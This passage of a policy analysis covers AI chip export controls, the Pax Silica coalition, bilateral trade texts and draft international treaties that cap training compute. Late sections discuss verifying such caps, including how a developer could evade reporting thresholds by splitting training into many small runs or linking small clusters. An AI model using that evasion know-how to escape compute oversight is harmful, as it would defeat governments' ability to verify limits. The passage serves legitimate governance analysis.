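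According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. This is unusual because the bureau normally writes export rules itself, but it apparently only published this one. A foreign government that wants to influence the next rule may be better off lobbying the Treasury and the White House.

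Congress wants to put some export controls into law, which would make them harder for a president to remove. As of 9 December 2026, the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained three export control bills, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months |
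| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to verify that exported chips have not gone to forbidden destinations |
| Match Act | Restricts sales of advanced chipmaking equipment |

The three bills were not yet law. Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill that would include them, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Lawmakers were already trying to add the three bills in July, when Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle, and he agreed on 3 December to include them (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Hours later he led a hearing at which senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that had reached China.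 The year before, Nvidia had successfully lobbied against a similar measure with the White House's support.

A location check can rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, and the chip returns an answer that only it could produce. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 150 kilometres and cannot be in China. A slow answer proves much less, because network congestion could also cause the delay.

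The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, recalls Nvidia staff saying privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put that in writing, and Foster has an interest in the bill's success.

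The wording of the Chip Security Act may be a bigger problem than the technology. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets it choose among several, including "periodic" inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. If the department chose such inspections over signals from the chips, the law might change little.

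### China's own controls

China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets containing them. Some foreign car factories stopped production within weeks. The United States meanwhile restricted sales of chip design software to China. China's export controls gave it the leverage to get that restriction lifted in July, as part of a deal to resume rare earth shipments.

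In October 2025 China copied the American method more closely. New rules would have required a Chinese licence for foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A €50 million Dutch machine would have fallen under Chinese law if it contained €50,000 worth of these materials, compared with €12.5 million in controlled parts under the general American threshold. Rare earths for making advanced chips would have faced case-by-case review. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the rules for a year. The United States suspended its rule extending its blacklist to majority-owned subsidiaries for the same period.

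China has used export controls just as effectively against a smaller country. In autumn 2025, the Dutch government issued an order giving it control over decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. European carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November.

The draft that China published on 16 October 2026 concerns knowledge more than materials. It would add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue, banning exports of 14 and restricting exports of 26. Twenty-three relate to AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports a proposed ban on exporting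 the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. The draft also covers designs for AI chips with stacked parts. Stacking is a way to get more performance out of older manufacturing processes.

The draft applies to running a restricted model in a foreign data centre, but not to foreigners who use it through an online interface. It exempts technology that is already public, so it does not cover the many models whose weights Chinese companies have published. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) adds that a separate rule requiring exporters to register in advance took effect on the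 day of the announcement.

China has less leverage over computing clusters than over rare earths, because foreign companies can build clusters with American technology, and most do. The controls would mainly affect countries that want Huawei's systems, since more of the know-how would need Beijing's approval. This is in some tension with China's promise to share AI with developing countries, and officials may well grant those licences freely. The draft could also help Beijing stop its own companies from moving their engineers and best technology abroad.

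### Whether the controls slowed China

The evidence that controls limited China's supply of chips is fairly good. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, whereas Nvidia was selling millions. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes advanced chips with older ones, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had no obvious reason to exaggerate the effect of American policy, but Egan quotes him as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

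Delays and gaps have weakened the effect of export controls. China bought nearly $50 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024, more than any other country, according to the industry association SEMI. It accounted for 49% of ASML's machine sales in the first half of that year, partly because Chinese factories were stocking up before new limits. Huawei also obtained more than two million AI chip dies from TSMC through an intermediary, by outside estimates, before TSMC discovered it in 2024. Huawei's chip output in 2025 therefore overstates what Chinese factories could produce alone. Chinese AI companies also gained computing power through smuggled chips and foreign data centres.

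Critics argue that the controls pushed China to build its own chip industry. Huang told the Senate that China should have access to older generations of chips so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Huang has a commercial interest in selling the chips, but the argument has some support, since revenue at Naura, China's largest maker of chip equipment, doubled between 2022 and 2024.

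China was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years earlier, and the fund has since received close to $100 billion. But the controls brought Chinese suppliers more customers. Before 2022, Chinese companies that could buy from Nvidia or Applied Materials had little reason to try a weaker local product, whatever the government wanted. Once they could not count on American supplies, they began to buy from Chinese companies, which could then improve their products. This effect would probably outlast the controls, because Beijing now discourages purchases of American products even when Washington allows them.

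The controls probably gave the United States an advantage of several years in the quantity of chips, but also mean that it will probably face a stronger Chinese competitor later. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much those years matter for AI. The two sides of the debate disagree about that far more than they disagree about chips.

### Agreement or compliance

Allied governments have agreed with part of the American policy. Dutch and Japanese officials also worry about Chinese military power, and the EU added items to its control list in 2025 under its own procedures. None of them has ordered its companies to defy the United States, as Britain and France did in 1982.

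But their agreement has limits. The Dutch government moved machines onto its own list after the United States had claimed authority over them. Techkoll reports that the defence bill would press allies to stop maintaining equipment in Chinese chip factories, which suggests that they have not already agreed to do so. ASML and Tokyo Electron earn a lot from maintenance, and without it the machines that China has stockpiled would gradually become less useful. Japan also has to consider Chinese retaliation. In 2024 Chinese officials reportedly warned it that its carmakers could lose access to essential minerals if it imposed further restrictions.

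Countries that buy chips have had even less say. Malaysia introduced its own permit rule in July 2025 to reassure the United States, which imposed a licence requirement on it anyway 16 months later. Other governments may conclude that copying American rules does not guarantee supply. They will still comply while Nvidia's chips are the best available, but they have good reason to look for a second supplier.

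## The US-led coalition on AI supply chains, and trade agreements that carry its rules

Export controls can stop a foreign company from buying or selling chips, but they can't create mines, ports or chip factories, and they work better when other governments adopt matching rules. The United States has sought other governments' cooperation by founding a coalition, Pax Silica (roughly "silicon peace"), whose texts are voluntary, and by putting stricter demands into trade agreements with individual countries.

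### Why a founder starts with a small group

A government that wants a common text can negotiate it with everyone, or agree it with a few close partners and then invite others to sign. The second way is faster, and later members can only accept or refuse the text, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. The founders can therefore ask for more than those states would have accepted if they had helped draft it. Each new signature can also put non-members at a greater disadvantage, since members may favour one another when they invest or approve exports.

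The United States had recently used this method for space. NASA and the State Department led the drafting of the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles for exploring the Moon and beyond, which eight countries signed in October 2020. By early 2026 about 60 countries had signed the same text, with India among the later signatories.

A founder that wants many members quickly has to ask for little at first. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, described expanding the membership first and then setting up working groups and projects, at the event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). The working groups and projects would therefore show whether members have to take on any obligations.

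### From seven signatories to 25

Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the coalition's first text in Washington on 12 December 2025. The text, published by Australia's Department of Industry as *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), affirms a commitment to "mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security" and calls a reliable supply chain indispensable. The State Department's fact sheet for the summit lists "compute and semiconductors" among the areas for cooperation, along with energy, minerals, logistics and manufacturing. American officials also spoke of mapping supply chains, investing jointly and protecting sensitive technologies.

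The declaration did not oblige any signatory to license an export or refuse a supplier. Two days later, Singapore's digital ministry called it "non-binding" in a statement on the country's participation (MDDI (2025)).

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026, followed by India in February, Sweden in March, Finland and the Philippines in April, and Norway in May, which brought the total to 14 signatories. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten more countries signed around the second summit in June. Italy became the 25th on 31 July, which matches the count in *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Some lists are slightly longer, possibly because they treat the European Union differently or include governments that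 signed only a related statement.

The Netherlands was one of the late signatories. It attended the first summit and supported the initiative within days, but did not formally join until June. It is one of the few members the United States could not replace, because it is home to ASML, and Dutch officials and companies worried that joining would bring more restrictions on sales to China. Their hesitation suggests that they expected the declaration to lead to firmer demands later, even though it contained none.

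According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU signed to strengthen chip supply chains, coordinate with trusted partners and create new opportunities for European business. The Commission also presented its signature as a contribution to European technological sovereignty. But France called the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report quoted in Tao's *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). The Commission answered that the declaration is a political statement without legal force.

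### A statement on AI for a wider circle

The June summit also produced a separate Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Thirty-five governments signed it, according to the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). At least ten of them must not have signed the original declaration, which had about 25 signatories.

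The text covers a broader subject, and its wording suits American policy. ITIF describes its aims as wider access to AI, faster development and use, and stronger digital infrastructure. According to MLex, the signatories favour policies for growth over strict regulation. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that Helberg called the text a shared commitment on AI for the years ahead.

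Under the statement, a government can widen "access" by removing obstacles to American cloud companies, without creating a fund or promising chips. Developing countries had asked for a different kind of access at the UN. Published summaries mention no limit on training runs and no duty to protect particular technologies. The statement seems to have been an easy first step for governments that did not want to join a supply-chain coalition, and it gave Washington 35 names to set against China's lists of supporters.

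### The San Francisco Declaration

Governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity on 15 November 2026, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat. The declaration is more demanding than the previous text and has far fewer signatories.

Reports differ slightly on how many countries signed. An article by the South Korean news site iNews24 lists nine, leaving out Singapore. The State Department's release, as relayed by 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), lists ten: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The caption to the department's photograph in Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, lists the same ten.

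They are the first ten signatories of the original declaration. The 15 governments that joined from March onwards were not in the founding group for the new text, so any that want to join it will have to sign wording that others settled.

Helberg expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign in the following week, and the *Financial Times* expected the European Commission to sign too. No report of their signatures had appeared by early December. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine others. The delay may be only procedural, but 观察者网 reports that some EU members found the American rules too broad and worried about losing their freedom to set their own technology policy.

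That fear probably comes from the definitions. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) says that "sensitive technologies" include software, materials, components, knowledge and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks. "Critical infrastructure" includes energy, transport, communications, logistics and digital platforms. Neither definition, as reported, names compute separately, though both cover most of what a data centre needs.

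The German company Zeiss, for example, makes the mirrors inside ASML's most advanced machines. The mirrors would count as components, the polishing method as a production process, and an engineer's experience as knowledge. If a working group later recommended limits on "sensitive technologies", Germany might already have accepted a definition covering all three. It could still reject the recommendation, but it would have to explain why a technology it had agreed was sensitive didn't need protection.

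In the protection clause, which iNews24 quotes in Korean, the signatories promise greater efforts to guard AI technologies that would give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally acquired. Each government decides what those efforts will be, since the declaration contains no common control list and no binding joint limits on exports to China, as 观察者网 points out.

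| Text | Signatories | Compute | Sensitive technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7, then 25 by August 2026 | An area for cooperation | Protection as a general aim |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | AI infrastructure and wider access | No specific duty reported |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Covered indirectly, through components and infrastructure | Shared definitions and a promise of greater efforts |

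The declaration provides for five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and technology security and resilience. The last group is the most likely place for talks on matching export controls. A working group of ten can compare licence lists, which a summit of 35 is too large to do, and Russia, which can block decisions in the Wassenaar Arrangement, isn't a member.

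### Money, cargo and a hub in the Philippines

Pax Silica has planned more projects than it has shown to be complete. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private and state investors would add more. A leading chip factory costs around $20 billion, so $250 million would cover just over 1% of one. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent.

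A cargo project in Panama could do more to shape rules. In August the department invited bids to build a "Silicon Highway", a platform that would combine customs declarations, manifests and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to estimate which cargo is risky. Qualifying cargo would pass through customs faster. The department capped each award at $50 million and gave applicants eight days to apply. It did not choose a technical standard for linking the platform to other systems, so the winning bidder may in practice choose one for every port that joins later.

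Such a platform might catch a chip shipment whose papers change in transit, but it would miss a smuggler who uses a genuine buyer as a front. It would also give shippers a reason to adopt its format without a treaty, because those outside the scheme would wait longer. As of mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had found no public record of an award.

The project in the Philippines is more concrete and more hotly disputed. In April the Philippine and US governments announced a 4,000-acre industrial zone north of Manila. A month later the head of the Philippine agency that owns the land said the United States had asked for American law to apply there and for its staff to have diplomatic immunity, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the aim was legal certainty for investors. By November tens of thousands of people were protesting (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign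 AI Pact In SF*). Farmers' groups feared losing land, and others objected to foreign control.

The dispute shows that hard bargaining in a voluntary coalition can take place over individual investments. The declaration the Philippines signed does not address jurisdiction over land. That question came up when the two governments negotiated a specific investment, and the Philippines could refuse a demand without leaving Pax Silica.

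### Trade agreements that ask for more

The United States has obtained stronger wording on export controls in bilateral trade talks, where it could threaten tariffs. Its joint statement with the European Union in August 2025 and the trade agreement it signed with Malaysia that October address the same concerns but use very different verbs.

| | EU–US joint statement | US–Malaysia agreement |
|---|---|---|
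| Form | Political statement | Agreement with numbered obligations |
| Typical verbs | "intends", "plans to work with" | "shall" |
| Export controls | Security requirements "in line with" American ones | Alignment with American controls; companies must not "backfill" |
| Purchases | At least $40 billion of American AI chips | About $150 billion of chips, aircraft parts and data centre equipment |
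| Tariff on most goods at the time | 15% | 19% |

Backfilling means selling a customer what American companies are no longer allowed to sell it. If the United States barred American companies from supplying a testing machine to a Chinese chip factory, a Malaysian company that supplied one instead would be backfilling. The EU statement has the softer aim of avoiding technology "leakage" to destinations of concern. In return, the United States will "endeavor to facilitate" chip exports to the EU once the EU has suitable security requirements. This commitment is weak, but it ties Europe's chip supply to Europe's rules more openly than any Pax Silica text does.

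The EU's $40 billion purchasing target is also a weaker commitment than it appears. That sum would buy about 1.3 million leading chips at $30,000 each, but the European Commission does not buy chips for Europe's data centre companies and cannot order them to choose Nvidia. The target reflects what officials expected private buyers to do, and many of those buyers would have bought American chips anyway.

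Malaysia's agreement goes furthest in a clause on imports. If the United States restricts imports from a third country for reasons of economic or national security, it can notify Malaysia, which must then adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree on a timetable. For example, if Washington banned Chinese-made servers, it could ask Malaysia to keep them out of Malaysian data centres too.

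The clause binds Malaysia only if the measure addresses a "shared" economic or national security concern. Malaysian ministers argued that their government would decide whether it shared a concern, which would in effect let it refuse. Domestic opponents replied that a small exporter could hardly refuse when the United States could raise tariffs on its goods. China expressed "grave concerns" about the clause to Malaysian officials in November 2025.

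The agreement has no independent court to settle the question. Its main sanction is that the United States can restore higher tariffs. That threat became much weaker in February 2026, before the agreement had entered into force, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind those tariffs did not authorise them. The administration could turn to other tariff laws, but those limit how long tariffs can last or require investigations. The clause can fairly be called "semi-binding" because it uses the word "shall" but depends on a threat that American courts can remove.

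There is little evidence that either text changed what governments did. Malaysia introduced its permit rule for American AI chips three months before it signed. The EU expanded its control list in September 2025, soon after the joint statement, but with items that governments had been discussing at Wassenaar for years. In both cases, existing security worries and dependence on suppliers explain the change at least as well as the trade texts do.

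Cambodia accepted terms much like Malaysia's on the same day, and both countries later joined WAICO. A government can thus promise in a trade agreement to follow American controls and still join China's organisation. Neither country has signed the Pax Silica Declaration, so American rules reach beyond the coalition's members.

### Why India and the Gulf states joined

India was not among the coalition's first signatories, and the opposition Congress party criticised the government for this. India joined on 20 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, India and the United States had published a framework for a trade agreement, in which they planned to increase trade in graphics processors and other data centre goods and to cooperate on export controls. The two texts are easier to understand together, because India wanted the chips and the United States wanted assurance about where they would go.

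Indian commentators disagreed about what India had joined. Singh and colleagues observe that popular media stressed semiconductors, while others saw a "club" whose members could control chokepoints in the supply chain. The State Department had presented the initiative as more about AI than chips. India had reasons to join on any of these readings. It was building its first large chip factories and needed foreign equipment and materials. It had also been in the second tier of the diffusion framework, so it knew how easily a US list could limit its purchases.

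India gave up little freedom in return. It still works with China in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, and it co-sponsored China's proposal on AI at the ITU conference in Doha while a member of Pax Silica. Its signature in San Francisco commits it somewhat more, since the working group on technology security may ask about Indian companies' trade with Russia.

For Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which need American licences for chips, signing was an easy way to present themselves as reliable partners before larger decisions on chip supply. Qatar was also behind its neighbours, which had announced much bigger AI projects. Israel had already signed the declaration when Qatar did, although the two countries have no diplomatic relations and Israel had bombed Doha four months earlier. A group text made signing easier for Qatar than a bilateral one would have.

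Saudi Arabia is not on published lists of Pax Silica members, yet the United States has approved large chip purchases by the country, so membership is not a condition for getting chips. The United Arab Emirates had also negotiated its campus and import quota months before the coalition existed, so its signature is better seen as a way to protect that agreement than as a condition of getting it.

### States in both coalitions

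Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a state in both groups. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration in late June 2026 and the WAICO agreement less than three weeks later. Some lists also include Singapore in WAICO, which would make it the only Pax Silica founder in both, but the evidence for its WAICO membership is weaker.

Kazakhstan borders China and Russia and sells them much of what it produces, so joining a group against either would be very risky. It also needs an American licence to import advanced AI chips. Pax Silica gives it another way to reach investors in its minerals and the officials who influence those licences. An American company agreed in November 2025 to develop large Kazakh deposits of tungsten, a metal that chipmakers use for tiny electrical connections. WAICO offers training, a seat on the Council and goodwill in Beijing. Since neither text requires Kazakhstan to exclude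 the other side's equipment, it can benefit from both while giving up almost nothing.

Kazakhstan may not be able to combine its two memberships for long. In August 2026 Reuters reported that the United States planned to tell partners that they must pick sides in the AI race with China. Kazakhstan was not among the ten in San Francisco. If Washington asked it to sign that declaration, keeping both memberships would be harder, particularly if officials began to treat Chinese-built networks as a route for unauthorised access.

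The two coalitions are closer in population than in compute. Pax Silica's members have roughly 2.8 billion people, counting the whole European Union, and about half are in India. WAICO's first 37 members have about 3.3 billion. But Pax Silica includes the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, and the countries that make lithography machines, most of the advanced memory and many of the chemicals for chipmaking. WAICO's members outside China own very little of this compute or manufacturing capacity.

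The published lists show no African signatory to the US-led Pax Silica, while the Chinese-led WAICO has several, including Kenya, Senegal and Tanzania. The absence of African members matters in UN votes, and it is odd for a coalition concerned with minerals, since the Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. Malaysia, which tests and packages about 13% of the world's chips, is in WAICO but not Pax Silica.

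### Objections to the coalition, and the replies

The most common complaint about Pax Silica is that it doesn't oblige its members to do anything. Lowy Institute's *Australia brings more than a quarry to Pax Silica* calls it "clear on purpose yet vague on implementation". The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* asks whether it will change supply, demand and investment at scale or be another well-intentioned declaration. Both articles are Australian and broadly favourable. The Lowy article treats the vagueness as an opportunity for Australia to shape what comes next. That is plausible for a founding member with minerals to sell, but less so for a country that joined in June.

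A related criticism is that the agenda has no clear boundary, stretching from mines and ports to data centres and AI regulation, and that a group working on all of them may finish little. The reply is that AI compute depends on this whole chain. China's rare earth controls stopped car factories within weeks, and they could also stop makers of chip equipment. A coalition that dealt only with chips would miss that weakness, but this does not mean that one group of diplomats should handle energy, customs and AI adoption together.

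Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips and took part in the first summit, but it has not signed the coalition's declaration. Many members do not recognise it as a state and would risk a dispute with China by signing beside it. Instead, the United States and Taiwan issued a separate joint statement in January 2026 supporting the declaration's principles. Taiwan can therefore cooperate in practice, but it has no equal part in writing the coalition's texts. Canada, a close US ally with large mineral reserves, has also remained an observer.

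European critics are more worried about who benefits. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that the United States finds a fragmented Europe easier to manage and that the lack of a common European chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining position. The way the EU joined partly supports this. The Netherlands negotiated over ASML's interests, France objected, and the Commission signed on behalf of all 27 members. Europe would have had more influence if it had offered ASML, Zeiss and its market as a package in December. None of the ten San Francisco signatories is an EU member, so their working groups could begin discussing European technology without one.

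China objects on principle. On 16 November its foreign ministry said that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that governments should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. Science and Technology Daily, an official newspaper, accused the ten signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain. Tao quotes Ding Chun of Fudan University, who warned that the US could apply its rules in Europe and press Europe to buy American products.

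Ding's warning has better support than China's official complaint. The trade texts with the EU and Malaysia combine alignment with purchases, as Ding describes. The charge of exclusivity is harder to sustain, because Pax Silica has more than tripled its membership and Kazakhstan has remained a member since signing the WAICO agreement. Pax Silica is still selective, since it has no clause like WAICO's that lets any state join as of right, and American officials have shown no interest in inviting China. China has also weakened its own case by using export licences to punish the Netherlands and to win concessions from the United States. Governments that joined Pax Silica to reduce their dependence on Chinese minerals were responding to China's actions.

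## Treaty limits on compute and the talks between the United States and China

Neither WAICO nor Pax Silica limits how much compute a member may use to train a model. Researchers, not governments, have drafted the treaties that would set such limits, and no government appears to have adopted any of these drafts as its position. President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 with AI on the agenda but announced no limit on compute. The drafts could still matter if a government suddenly wanted a deal, because they already contain definitions, numbers and procedures that it would otherwise need months to write.

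### The main designs

In September 2024, Belfield proposed using the chip trade to enforce AI safety rules. An International AI Agency, a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would write safeguards for frontier AI and check whether governments apply them. Members of a separate Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any country the agency had not found compliant. Belfield bases this condition on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't comply with IAEA safeguards.

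The agreement would at first need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea as active members. One to three companies handle many steps in the AI chip supply chain, whereas between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the items that nuclear suppliers control. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country could not escape the rules for long by stockpiling them.

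Belfield expected large chip buyers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent such conditions. The United States has already given away part of the incentive that Belfield's design depends on by approving its Gulf chip deals, and it would have to reopen those deals to add AI safety rules. China would gain a possible way out of the export controls, although Belfield accepts that it might still see the agreement as hostile.

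The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies more on hardware. Governments would agree on a ceiling for training runs, and chipmakers would build chips that stop working at the ceiling or when a licence expires. A registry would follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, while export controls and production quotas would limit how many chips reach the market. An expert panel would revise the ceiling when newer models achieved the same test results with less compute. The proposal's main weakness is that several of the chip features it needs don't exist yet.

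The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using larger models from before the agreement but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

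Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ban's compute limit below what some models already in use required. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times the limit, and they count 50 to 100 models above it in mid-2025. As precedents, they cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out thousands of warheads.

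The draft gives the United States and China almost all the power. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of the agreement's technical body. In an emergency, the body's head could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. The initial thresholds would probably last, since either government could block a permanent change. India, the European Union and the Gulf states could speak by invitation but not vote, unless the council later admitted them. Their main benefit from joining would be access to chips, which non-members would normally be refused. For Taiwan, Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the current one for its nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects even though Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

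### Limits that differ by a factor of a thousand

*How to Catch a GPU* compares the thresholds in the pause-button proposal and the MIRI draft with those in two other plans from 2025: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The comparison does not include Belfield's design.

| Threshold | Pause button | MIRI draft | *A Narrow Path* | *Keep the Future Human* |
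|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on training, FLOP | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| Ban on further training of a finished model, FLOP | None | 10²³ | None | None |
| Licence or monitoring for training, FLOP | None | 10²² | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Ban on computing speed, operations per second | None | None | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| Licence or monitoring for hardware | None | 16 H100s | 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) | 10¹⁸ operations per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

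The pause button proposal gives 10²⁵ as an example of what regulatory proposals cite, so the figure is less firm than the table suggests. The proposal says more about how to enforce a ceiling than about where to set it.

The drafters disagree so widely because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. Scher and colleagues choose a low cap because of this uncertainty. A cap of 10²⁷ would have left room for growth when it was proposed, but if growth has kept to its earlier trend, the largest training runs have now passed it too. In that case, all four plans would require the leading companies to train smaller models than they do today.

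### Why one draft starts monitoring at 16 chips

The MIRI draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. One H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that:

16 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second

- 10²² ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (6.3 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 158 million seconds, or about five years

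The owner of 16 chips could thus reach the lower threshold in under three weeks without anyone noticing, but would need about five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% use and 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast. Either way, the small clusters that the draft leaves alone are too slow to make a banned run practical. The 16-chip limit also does not affect hobbyists, because 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. The American limit on data centres that serve Chinese companies, at about 758 H100s, is 47 times as high.

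The calculation assumes that small clusters work separately. If 100 groups of 16 chips could work together perfectly over the internet, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days. The draft forbids such cooperation and makes it harder by limiting each unmonitored group's memory. But Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to ten billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari also cites a RAND Corporation calculation that a developer could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP each, none of which would exceed the level at which the MIRI draft requires a report.

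Better algorithms cause a more serious problem here, as they do for any fixed threshold. If they keep cutting the compute needed by two-thirds a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then in two years a developer could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP using about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 200 days. The draft therefore restricts both training and research into making general-purpose training more efficient. Its drafters call the research restriction unfortunate but necessary, and think it enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the required skills. This is probably the hardest part of the draft for a democracy to accept, since it would mean interviewing researchers and tracking their work.

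In August 2025, Scher and colleagues concentrated on stopping new training because they did not think it was obvious that existing models could do much to advance AI research. That assumption has become harder to defend. Less than a year later, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace "automated AI development", according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If models can do much of the research, inspectors would have to learn what the models are working on, which is much harder than learning whether a cluster is training a new model.

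### Finding the chips

A party to such a treaty would have to watch declared data centres, track new chips, and find any chips that another party had hidden. For the first task, the MIRI draft would require each government to move all its larger clusters into declared sites within 120 days and list their location, type, quantity and serial numbers in a register. Each government would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty also included lists of ships, and that the START parties exchanged coordinates and diagrams of their missile sites.

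At the declared sites, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to check whether the results match. If none of this gave enough assurance, they could have the chips switched off. Tracking new chips should also be feasible while so few companies make the advanced processors, the memory and the machines.

Hidden chips are the hardest part of verifying a limit on compute. Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Satellites can reliably detect facilities with about 10,000 or more H100s, mostly by their large cooling equipment. A facility with 1,000 uses coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre container. The 10,000 estimate comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies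 may do better.

The size of the largest cluster a country could hide determines which caps anyone can verify. The following times assume the chips run at 40% of their top speed.

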